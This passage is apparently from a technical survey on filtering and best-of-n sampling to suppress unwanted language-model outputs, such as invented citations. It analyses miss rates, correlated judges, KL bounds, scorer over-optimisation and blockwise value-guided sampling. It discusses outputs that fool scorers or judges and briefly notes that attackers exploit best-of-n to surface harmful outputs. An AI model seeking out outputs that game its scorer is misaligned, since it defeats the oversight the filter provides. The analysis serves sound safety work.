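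They also prove that good results with few draws don't predict good results with many. Lenient and strict thresholds depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve, and little can be inferred about one end from the other. In one experiment, a small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, and two larger Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored the answers. The two scorers gave the same accuracy when the system drew few answers, but their accuracies diverged as the number grew. A developer therefore has to measure m at the threshold they will use. At strict thresholds this takes many labelled outputs, because few unwanted ones pass.

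A strict threshold also works only if the system can make several attempts. Iyengar tested a language model that judges whether an AI agent's code change fixes a reported software bug. When the system had only one attempt, adding this filter lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good fixes. The best choice was no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

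### How many attempts to allow

The odds among returned answers don't depend on the limit, but the share of requests that end badly does. For a limit of k attempts, Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of returning an acceptable output. In the notation used here, it is

(1 − p)(1 − f)/a × (1 − (1 − a)^k)

The fraction is the share of passing outputs that are acceptable, and the other factor is the chance that at least one output passes within k attempts. Replacing (1 − p)(1 − f) in the numerator with pm gives the chance of returning an unwanted output.

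With the example filter at p = 95%, ten attempts give 33% of requests an acceptable answer, 31% an unwanted one and 36% none. With fifty attempts, the figures are 51%, 49% and under 1%. Nearly half of the answers added by the extra attempts are unwanted.

When prompts differ, extra attempts do more harm than the average base rate suggests, because the odds formula holds for each prompt separately. Take the earlier mixture, in which 99% of prompts have a base rate of 0.1% and 1% have a base rate of 99%. On the bad prompts, the filter lowers the odds of an unwanted answer from 99 to 5, so 83% of the answers that pass are unwanted. If the system keeps drawing until an answer passes, 0.84% of all requests end with an unwanted output. That is 15 times the share of about 0.06% that the formula gives for the average base rate of 1.1%.

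| Limit on attempts | Requests with an unwanted output | Requests with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 0.39% | 0.54% |
| None | 0.84% | 0% |

With a perfect filter, a limit only saves computation. Here it also protects users, because whatever passes after several rejections is probably a miss.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect in code. Their filter was the handful of tests that come with each task in the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. They checked whether accepted programs really worked by running them against the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The filter made essentially no false blocks, so its only errors were misses.

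Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of programs accepted by the filter that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling was lower for weaker models. For several of them, it was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, achieved with a single attempt and no filter. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests.

A simplified model that they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the mechanism. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs on both kinds of task. Among the programs that pass, 4% are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. The share of accepted programs that are wrong therefore rises from 16% on the first attempt to 42%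 on the second and 58% on the third.

In this model, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is still slightly worth making, but a third does more harm than good, even if computing costs nothing. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one attempt. If it does more than about five times as much harm, the language model shouldn't be used for these tasks at all.

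The measured results were similar. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison. Across settings, it was often below ten. For some models, though, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limit was much higher when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The right limit also depends on how much harm an error does, which their benchmarks can't measure.

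Other evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes early. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied systems that keep the highest-scoring of k answers. Across 185 sets of scored answers, the median accuracy curve was within about 3 percentage points of its best value by k = 10. They warn against choosing the best k directly from such a curve, because a point can look best by luck. For 100 questions and up to 64 answers each, a standard method would need 192,000 answers to estimate the whole curve to within 3 points.

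Weaker models do worse in these tests because they write more wrong programs, even though the tests miss a smaller share of them. Iyengar measured the miss rate m directly on HumanEval+ for 17 models and found that it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so simple tests miss them more often. If, to use made-up base rates, 90% of the weak model's programs and 10% of the strong model's were wrong, those two miss rates would give an unwanted share after filtering of 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one.

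A developer who switches to a better model can't assume the filter's old miss rate still holds. Resetting the filter's threshold for the new model is a partial remedy, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 19 reward models as filters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19 filters. Once each model had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 filters, which is what chance would produce.

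### Filters that share mistakes

A developer can also add a second filter and accept only outputs that pass both. If two copies of the example filter made independent mistakes, the combined miss rate would be 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, and the false-block rate would be about 2%, which would divide the odds by nearly 400. But if the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, the combined miss rate is 2.5%, and the odds fall only by a factor of 39. If 2% of unwanted outputs get past every available filter, adding more filters can't bring the miss rate below 2%.

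Language models used as judges share many of their mistakes. Iyengar studied eight judges that checked answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight.

A majority vote can then make matters worse. If a wrong answer fools 60% of judges, a majority of nine judges picked independently at random accepts it 73% of the time. If it fools 30% of judges, the vote cuts acceptance from 30% to 10%. Whether voting helps overall depends on which kind of wrong answer is more common, and on what the vote does to correct answers. Iyengar's exact condition is that adding judges lowers the ceiling, and so does harm, when it raises m/(1 − f).

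On MATH-500, moving from one judge to a majority vote of nine slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers, from 93.1% to 95.5%. The eight extra calls barely changed the measured success rate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judges cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accepted 7% more of the correct ones. There the vote raised success by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

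Judges from different companies can still make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

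Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reported a similar result for judges comparing the quality of answers. Ten such judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

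Filters that work in different ways are more likely to miss different things. For citations, a database lookup and a language model's judgement would probably be a better pair than two language models. A developer can measure a pair's combined miss rate by running both filters on the same labelled set of unwanted outputs and counting how many get past both. Multiplying the two separate miss rates can give a figure that is many times too low.

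## What can best-of-n sampling guarantee, and what is beyond its reach?

A filter uses a scorer only to check whether each output's score passes a threshold. Best-of-n sampling instead ranks n outputs by score and picks the highest-scoring one. There is a limit to how far this can change what users see, and it depends only on n, whatever the scorer.

### How far the outputs move

We can arrange all the outputs that the reference model could give to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, ordered from the lowest score to the highest, with each output taking up a length equal to its probability. Drawing an output from the model is then the same as picking a random point on the line and taking the output there. Best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the output at the one furthest to the right.

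That point lies below t only if all n points do, which has probability t^n. Its density is therefore n·t^(n−1), while the density of a single random point is 1 everywhere. Averaging the logarithm of their ratio over the new distribution gives the KL divergence:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln t)

For the largest of n random points, ln t averages −1/n, because the integral of n·t^(n−1)·ln t from 0 to 1 is −1/n. So

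KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence from the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats every point on the line as a different output, but a likely output covers a long stretch of the line. Best-of-n favours the right-hand end of that stretch over the left-hand end, and the formula counts this as a change even though the user gets the same output either way.

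A simple example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring output with probability 1/2^n, so its KL divergence from the original model can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 1,000, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 5.9 nats.

If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is much less than 1. Long free text usually meets this condition, but short factual answers often don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high by the time n reached 20.

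They also show how to use ε, the probability that the reference model gives to the returned output, to estimate the true divergence. The simplest estimate is ln((1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε), and its average is never below the true divergence. It is close to ln n when nε is small and to ln(1/ε) when nε is large.

The last column of the table shows the *win rate*, the chance that the returned output scores higher than a fresh output from the reference model, with ties counting as half. A high win rate shows only that the outputs score well. The win rate can't exceed n/(n + 1), because if we draw n + 1 outputs and set one aside at random for the reference model, the highest-scoring output is among the other n with that probability. Ties lower the win rate, so in the two-output example it never exceeds 75%.

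Resampling until an output passes a score threshold can match the win rate of best-of-n with about half the draws. If a share a of outputs passes, the win rate is 1 − a/2 and the divergence from the original model is ln(1/a). Matching the win rate of best-of-64 takes 32.5 draws on average, but the divergence is 3.5 nats instead of 3.2. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between win rate and divergence, while the threshold method raises scores more for the same computation.

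### A limit on new harms

Best-of-n can only return one of the n outputs it samples from the reference model. If an event has probability q in one draw, the probability that it appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is at most nq. Best-of-n therefore can't make any event more than n times as likely.

However bad the scorer is, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model. Suppose the citation assistant insults the user in one output per million, and the scorer happens to give insults its top score. With best-of-64, users see at most 64 insults per million answers, and they see none if the reference model never produces any. Training offers no such guarantee, because a model trained against the same scorer could learn to insult every user.

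Similarly, a filter with resampling multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/a, which is 1.25 for the example filter at p = 20%.

Best-of-n sampling can make a behaviour at most n times as common, but this limit is loose when n is large. A behaviour that occurs once in a billion messages would appear two or three times a day across 2.5 billion daily messages. Best-of-1,000 sampling with a scorer that favours the behaviour could raise that to 2,500. Attackers exploit the same effect by drawing many outputs and keeping the most harmful.

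### A limit on reach

The nq bound also limits how often best-of-n returns outputs the developer wants. If the model writes an acceptable output once in a million draws, best-of-64 returns one at most 0.0064% of the time. Each further nat of divergence multiplies the number of draws needed by about 2.7, so a shift of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws.

Training can go further because each step starts from the model the previous step produced, whereas best-of-n always draws from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to raise the score, on models from the GPT-3 family. Best-of-n outputs diverged from the reference model by about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for similar gains. Without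 a penalty on divergence, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Small changes also add up over a long output. The divergence of a whole output is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026), so an average divergence of 0.02 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens.

In practice, training can change some parts of an output much more than others. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the differences were largest in the first few tokens, then dropped sharply. Training had made certain openings more likely. Sampling can imitate this change if the opening isn't too rare. If one in 20 of the reference model's outputs starts that way, a few dozen draws will probably include one.

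Some newer measurements are very large, but they don't show that training went further than best-of-n could. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) trained two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on three tasks. The divergence was between 0.4 and 71 nats after reinforcement learning, and between 9 and 1,255 nats after supervised training on a larger model's answers. These figures are for KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the original model's outputs instead of the trained model's. In that direction, best-of-n can reach n − 1 − ln n, which is 59 nats at n = 64 and 1,255 nats at about n = 1,260. The two directions give similar values only when the shift is small, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) suggests was the case for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it trained on maths.

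A change that produces a larger divergence isn't necessarily more useful or more harmful. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods, because some changes to a model add divergence without affecting any score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a great deal. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that divergence determines how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities, but *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting.

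Suppressing a behaviour usually requires only a modest shift in the model's output distribution. Even when 99.9% of outputs show the behaviour, removing it completely can take as little as 6.9 nats of KL divergence, so best-of-n sampling falls short only when acceptable outputs are very rare.

### Using best-of-n to suppress a behaviour

If the scorer ranks every acceptable output above every unwanted one, best-of-n returns an unwanted output only when all n draws are unwanted. This happens with probability p^n, where p is the chance that any single, independent draw is unwanted. If 20% of draws contain invented citations, sampling four reduces the share of returned outputs that contain them to 0.16%. If 95% do, even 64 draws leave 3.8%.

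A perfect filter limited to n attempts fails to find an acceptable output as often as best-of-n does, but it can then abstain, while best-of-n always returns an output. On a prompt with p_x = 99%, best-of-64 gives the user an invented citation 53% of the time. Best-of-n also makes all n draws on every request, while the filter stops at the first acceptable output. If best-of-n is given a minimum score, it can abstain when no output reaches it, but it still makes all n draws.

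Best-of-n also keeps favouring higher-scoring outputs after the unwanted behaviour is gone. In the earlier example with eight equally likely real works and p = 20%, suppose the scorer ranks the invented citations last and gives each real work a different score.

| Method | Invented citations | Highest-scoring real work | Lowest-scoring real work | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
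| Perfect filter with resampling | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.16% | 34% | 0.65% | 0.63 |
| Best-of-16 | Almost 0% | 81% | Almost 0% | 1.7 |
| Best-of-64 | Almost 0% | 99.9% | Almost 0% | 2.3 |

By n = 64, the assistant names the same work almost every time. The developer wanted real citations, but filtering has also removed nearly all the variety among them. This is an improvement if the highest-scoring work is the best answer to every such request. But if the scorer just gives higher scores to famous papers or long titles, users rarely see the other seven relevant works and don't get a better answer in exchange.

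The extra divergence comes from score differences among acceptable outputs. If the scorer gave all real works the same score and the system broke ties at random, the divergence would stay below 0.22 nats at any n. The two-output example works the same way.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

A scorer's worst mistakes are unwanted outputs that it ranks near the top, because best-of-n seeks them out. Suppose again that p = 20%. The scorer puts nearly all invented citations at the bottom, but 0.1% of all outputs are convincing fakes that it ranks above everything else. The share of unwanted answers is then 1 − 0.999^n + 0.199^n:

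| n | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.53% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The first few draws get rid of the obvious fakes, and each draw after that is another chance to find a convincing one. This is *over-optimisation*, which means pursuing a high score until the thing it is supposed to measure gets worse. A filter that uses the same scorer but rejects only the bottom group would return 0.12% unwanted answers however many attempts it made, because it accepts convincing fakes and real citations alike.

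Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those as scorers, and checked the chosen outputs against the large one. The true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the scorer. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

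According to this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. If the best choice were n = 19, at about 2 nats, then 8,100 draws would give no better answers than a single draw. Larger scorers and more training data delayed the decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the scorer was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall, because under their assumptions noise alone would reduce the gains but never reverse them.

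Training the model with reinforcement learning also led to over-optimisation in the same study, although it reached a higher peak than best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### How much an imperfect scorer can achieve

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close any selection method can get to a good target distribution π* when its scorer is imperfect. Two quantities set the limit. The first is the scorer's error, ε, where ε² is the mean squared difference between score and true reward on the reference model's outputs. The second is *coverage*:

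C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over the target's outputs

A small C means that the reference model already produces the target's outputs fairly often. Suppose the target is the reference model with its unwanted outputs removed, and p is the probability that the reference model produces an unwanted output. The ratio is then 1/(1 − p) for every remaining output, and C is the average number of draws a perfect filter needs to find an acceptable one.

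Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method that works from samples and scores, there are cases where the expected true reward falls short of the target's by at least ¼ × √(Cε²). More computation can't remove this shortfall. For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the shortfall by

C/n + √(nε²)

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good output, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is over-optimisation, and it follows from the nq bound. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so it can raise the scorer's mean squared error by at most a factor of n.

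The best n balances the two terms, but the shortfall then shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of n does better. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If C is close to 1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is roughly 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, weights each output by how far its score exceeds a cut-off:

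π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, score(y) − λ)/β

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm uses a batch of samples to set the cut-off λ so that the probabilities add up to one. It then draws new outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, which has a maximum because scores do. Drawing more outputs makes the result more accurate without pushing it further towards the top scores. With the right β, the shortfall matches the theoretical limit up to a constant, but that β depends on C and ε, which the developer usually doesn't know.

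The experiments support the claim about over-optimisation more clearly than the claim of better results. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on maths and science questions, with up to 8,192 draws for each. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four scorers, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school maths by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest scorer, best-of-n gained 13.1% and their method gained 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured their method, because they chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

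They suspect that the gaps were small because the answers were either right or wrong. The ε^(2/3) problem arises when the target makes a few outputs far more likely than the reference model does. If the target only removes wrong answers, it raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and a well-chosen n is close to optimal. The same holds for suppressing a behaviour, as long as all acceptable outputs count as equally good.

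The best rule may also differ from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how the scores are distributed near the top for each prompt. It behaves more like best-of-n when very high scores are rare, and selects more cautiously when many outputs score close to the maximum. The paper reports better results than with any fixed rule across maths, multiple-choice and preference tests.

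### The case for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring both success and error differently. They measure success by the win rate against the reference model, judged by the true reward. A scorer's error, ε_pw, is roughly how often it puts two random outputs from the reference model in the wrong order. They argue that this fits practice better, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. Squared error also changes when all scores are multiplied by ten, even though best-of-n still picks the same output.

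On these measures, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

n × ε_pw + E_n

where E_n is the amount of the target's probability that exceeds n times the reference model's. For suppression, E_n is zero once n reaches 1/(1 − p). Sriraman and Block prove that no method can guarantee a better trade-off between these two terms, apart from a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore about as good as any method that works from samples and scores. But the first term still grows with n, so too many draws still cause over-optimisation.

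The two papers are compatible, but they differ on how much a rare, large mistake should count. Suppose one output in 10,000 is disastrous and the scorer ranks it highly. A developer who measures expected reward can give that output a very large penalty, but a win rate counts it as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy sentence. Sriraman and Block show that a small ε_pw can't guarantee a small loss of expected reward. When outputs are simply acceptable or unwanted, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. If a few unwanted outputs are far worse than the rest, expected reward is the safer measure. Both sets of results leave out constants, so the developer still has to find a good n by testing.

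Sriraman and Block propose preventing over-optimisation by drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top 1/M of scores. This rule makes no output much more than M times as likely as it was under the original model, however large N is, and the shortfall is at most about M × ε_pw + E_M + 1/N. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than this rule on win rate.

As N grows, their rule becomes the same as resampling with a filter that accepts the top 1/M of the reference model's outputs. For suppression, though, accepting a fixed share is risky because base rates vary between prompts. Accepting the top 80% works well on a prompt with p_x = 20%, but on one with p_x = 99% it lets through 79 invented citations for every real one, even with a perfect scorer. A fixed score threshold would reject all 79 if a given score means the same thing on both prompts.

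## Should a filter check every token, every block or the whole output?

The filters and scorers described so far check only finished outputs, so if one part of a long output is unwanted, the system throws away the good parts too. Checking each block as the model writes it avoids that waste, but it can change which acceptable outputs users get. If the filter is imperfect, checking by block can also let more unwanted outputs through.

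### What blockwise checking saves

Suppose a user asks the citation assistant for a reading list of 20 works. Each citation is a block and has a 90% chance of being real, independently of the others. The chance that a whole list contains no invented citations is then 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a perfect filter checks only finished lists, the system writes an average of 8.2 lists, or about 165 citations, for each list it accepts. If the filter checks each citation as it appears and the system redraws only the invented ones, it writes an average of about 22 citations per accepted list.

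In general, for L blocks that are each clean with probability c, whole-output resampling generates L/c^L blocks on average and blockwise resampling L/c.

| Chance that a block is clean | Whole output | Whole output, starting over at the first unclean block | Blockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| 90% | 165 | 72 | 22 |
| 50% | 21 million | 2.1 million | 40 |

The third column shows a more efficient version of whole-output resampling. The system drops a list as soon as an invented citation appears and begins a new one. Users get exactly the same distribution of lists, because the filter would have rejected the dropped lists at the end.

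In this example, all three methods also move the output distribution by the same amount, which is 20 × ln(1/0.9) = 2.1 nats in the 90% case and 20 × ln(1/0.5) = 13.9 nats in the 50% case. Whole-output resampling still needs e^D draws for a shift of D nats, but blockwise resampling makes a small part of the shift at each block, so its computation grows in proportion to the output's length. It can therefore reach distributions that would take whole-output methods impractically many draws.

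Rohatgi and colleagues describe the difference with two numbers. *Sequence-level coverage* is the largest factor by which any whole output's probability has to rise, and it sets the running time of whole-output resampling. *Action-level coverage* is the same factor for a single block, given the text before it. In the 50% case, sequence-level coverage is about a million and action-level coverage is 2. The running time of an ideal blockwise method grows with action-level coverage times the number of blocks.

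But a block has to be large enough to check. A database lookup can't confirm half a title, so the natural block for this assistant is one citation. Smaller blocks also require more checks, which produce more false rejections. If the example filter (m = 5%, f = 1%) checks 20 clean blocks and the system refuses after any rejection, it refuses 18% of clean outputs. With a check on each of 500 tokens, it would refuse over 99% of them, and reducing that to 1% would require a false-block rate of 0.002% per token. False rejections matter much less if the system redraws only the rejected block, but each check still takes time.

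### What it changes

The reading list is an easy case because one citation has no effect on the next. Usually the early part of an output affects the rest. Suppose an answer has two blocks, and the first is equally likely to be a good opening or a bad one. The second block is clean 90% of the time after the good opening and 10% of the time after the bad one. Neither opening contains anything unwanted itself. For instance, the good one might introduce a well-studied question, and the bad one might lead into a citation for a result nobody has proved.

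If the system resamples the whole output with a perfect filter, 45% of all draws have the good opening and pass, and 5% have the bad opening and pass, so 90% of the returned answers have the good opening. If the system redraws only the second block, the opening stays fixed, so half of the users get an answer that starts badly and ends with one of the few clean endings available. The filter might pass a real paper that has little to do with the promise.

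Blockwise resampling also generates more text here, at 6.6 blocks per answer compared with 4 for whole-output resampling, because it needs ten attempts on average to find an acceptable continuation of the bad opening. It also moves the distribution further from the model's original one, by 1.2 nats instead of 0.69.

An imperfect filter makes the problem worse. The example filter divides the odds of an unwanted ending by about 20 after either opening. After the bad opening, the odds are 9 to 1 before filtering, so 31% of the endings that pass are unwanted. With the same filter, 16% of answers over both openings are unwanted under blockwise resampling, compared with 4.8% under whole-output resampling.

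A developer can choose something in between by limiting the attempts at the second block and then starting over with a new opening:

| Attempts at the second block before starting over | Answers with the good opening (perfect filter) | Blocks generated (perfect filter) | Unwanted answers (example filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as whole output) | 90% | 4.0 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 79% | 4.6 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 61% | 5.8 | 14% |
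| No limit | 50% | 6.6 | 16% |

When a block keeps failing, the problem is often in the text before it. Starting over immediately is then the best policy for a short output, but it may take too much compute for a long one, as in the 50% row of the first table.

### Predicting how a partial output will end

The system could avoid this trade-off if it could compute at the first block how likely each opening was to lead to an acceptable output. The *value* of a partial output is the probability that the reference model will end with an acceptable output if it continues from there. The good opening has a value of 0.9 and the bad one 0.1. A *value function*, V, gives this probability for every partial output.

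By Bayes' rule, an opening's share of the acceptable outputs is proportional to its own probability times its value. The same is true at every later block. If π* is the distribution that whole-output resampling produces with a perfect filter, then

π*(next block | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next block | text so far) × V(text so far + next block)

To sample from the right-hand side, the system draws a block from the reference model and accepts it with probability equal to its value. It keeps the good opening nine times as often as the bad one, so 90% of answers have the good opening, the same share as with whole-output resampling. If the values are exact, this works for any number of blocks, and the system can keep most of the saving. A plain check for unclean blocks gives the same result only if all clean partial outputs of the same length have the same value, as they do in the reading list.

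Exact values are rarely available. A developer could estimate one by finishing the same partial output many times and counting the acceptable endings, but doing this at every block would use up much of the saving. Instead, developers usually generate many complete outputs with the reference model in advance, label each one, and train a predictor to predict the final label from the text up to each point. The predictor makes errors, and the system uses it at every block.

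### Small errors and backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues use an example with a three-letter alphabet to show how these errors can build up. The reference model writes a string of a's, b's and c's, with each letter equally likely, and any string containing a c is unwanted. The target is therefore a random string of a's and b's. Their imperfect value function is correct except when the latest letter is an a, when it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

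With ε = 10%, blockwise sampling picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference over 20 letters. Over 10,000 letters, blockwise sampling produces about 5,240 a's, while a string from the target would almost never have more than 5,200. The standard measure of the difference is *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In this example it is about 8% for 20 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it reaches a constant level.

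None of these strings contains a c, so the filter still blocks what it should, but it distorts the mix of acceptable outputs. Their other example is more worrying for suppression. It uses a value function that is accurate but one block late. When the system chooses a block, every candidate gets the same value, so users get the reference model's outputs unchanged. The late values are never wrong by more than a factor of two, and after the next block they show whether the previous choice was a bad one, but the system can't go back and correct it.

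Their algorithm, VGB, adds that option. At each step, it leaves the text unchanged half the time, which the proof requires. Otherwise, it either adds a block or deletes the last one, choosing in proportion to a weight for each option. The weight for adding a particular block is the reference model's probability for it times the estimated value of the longer text. The weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current text.

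If the estimate for a partial output is too high, the algorithm reaches that output too often. But the same estimate also sets the weight for deleting the last block, so the algorithm leaves too often as well. In the long run these effects cancel, and finished outputs appear in exactly the right proportions if the check on finished outputs is exact. Errors in the estimates for partial outputs affect only how long this takes.

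Backtracking can be slow. With perfect values, the weights for adding a block sum to the weight for deleting one, so the algorithm moves backwards as often as forwards. Such a random walk needs about H² steps to cover H blocks. The algorithm may also stop on an unfinished output and have to run again, which raises the total to about H³, but Rohatgi and colleagues explain how to reduce this to H². For 20 blocks, H² is 400 and H³ is 8,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Backtracking would waste computation when each block is clean 90% of the time, because whole-output resampling then needs only 165 blocks. It could save a great deal of computation if each block is clean half the time and simple blockwise resampling distorts the results.

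This guarantee assumes that every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. If the estimates are accurate only on average and there is no exact final check, the bound on the number of steps grows with H^5 and the guarantee is weaker. For 20 blocks, the weaker guarantee allows 10% of the target's outputs to be almost entirely missing and the rest to be up to 9,600 times too rare, even when the average error is close to zero.

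*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves strong guarantees under the same assumptions for *particle filtering*, which extends many partial outputs in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Running them in parallel makes the waiting time grow roughly with H instead of H², but total computation does not fall in the same way.

The experiments with VGB were small. On the three-letter task with a trained value function, VGB's outputs were closer to the target than blockwise resampling's, and the gap widened with length. Another test used a small model trained on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square. The researchers gave it openings made only of round brackets, which it completed poorly. They compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and blockwise resampling, trying both of those methods with blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and 2 to 32 candidates. No setting of either method beat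 VGB on both accuracy and variety.

When a half-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was about a quarter lower than blockwise resampling's, but there was no clear difference in the types of data the test cases used. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the gains required extra computation. They also stopped the algorithm at the first finished output to save time, which can bias the results.

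They also tested text that must obey a formal rule. The standard method forbids every token that would break the rule at that point. This is in effect a value function that detects whether the text has already failed but doesn't predict how it will continue, much like the plain filter in the two-opening example. VGB produced more coherent text than this method, so even an error-free token-level check can push a model into awkward continuations.

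### Keeping the best block

A value function can also score candidates in blockwise best-of-n, which keeps the best of several candidates for each block. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a value function for a reward and used it to compare partial answers from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was the length of the answer, choosing among 6 candidates per block did about as well as choosing among 50 whole answers.

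The saving was less useful for rewards that are harder to predict. For helpful and harmless answers, and for summaries, blockwise selection beat some training methods but did not match whole-output best-of-n at the same KL divergence. The value functions' lower accuracy was probably part of the reason. Given two finished answers, they identified the one people had preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. For helpfulness and harmlessness, applying the value function to every token hardly improved on the training methods.

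The divergence has a simple upper bound, which Beirami and colleagues prove in an appendix. Divergences add up from block to block, and each block is an ordinary best-of-n choice, so the bound for whole outputs applies to each one. With blocks of B tokens,

KL ≤ (average number of blocks) × (ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where an unfinished last block counts as a full one. For an answer of 256 tokens and n = 16:

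| Block size (tokens) | Blocks | KL bound (nats) | Most that any output's probability can grow | Scores to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
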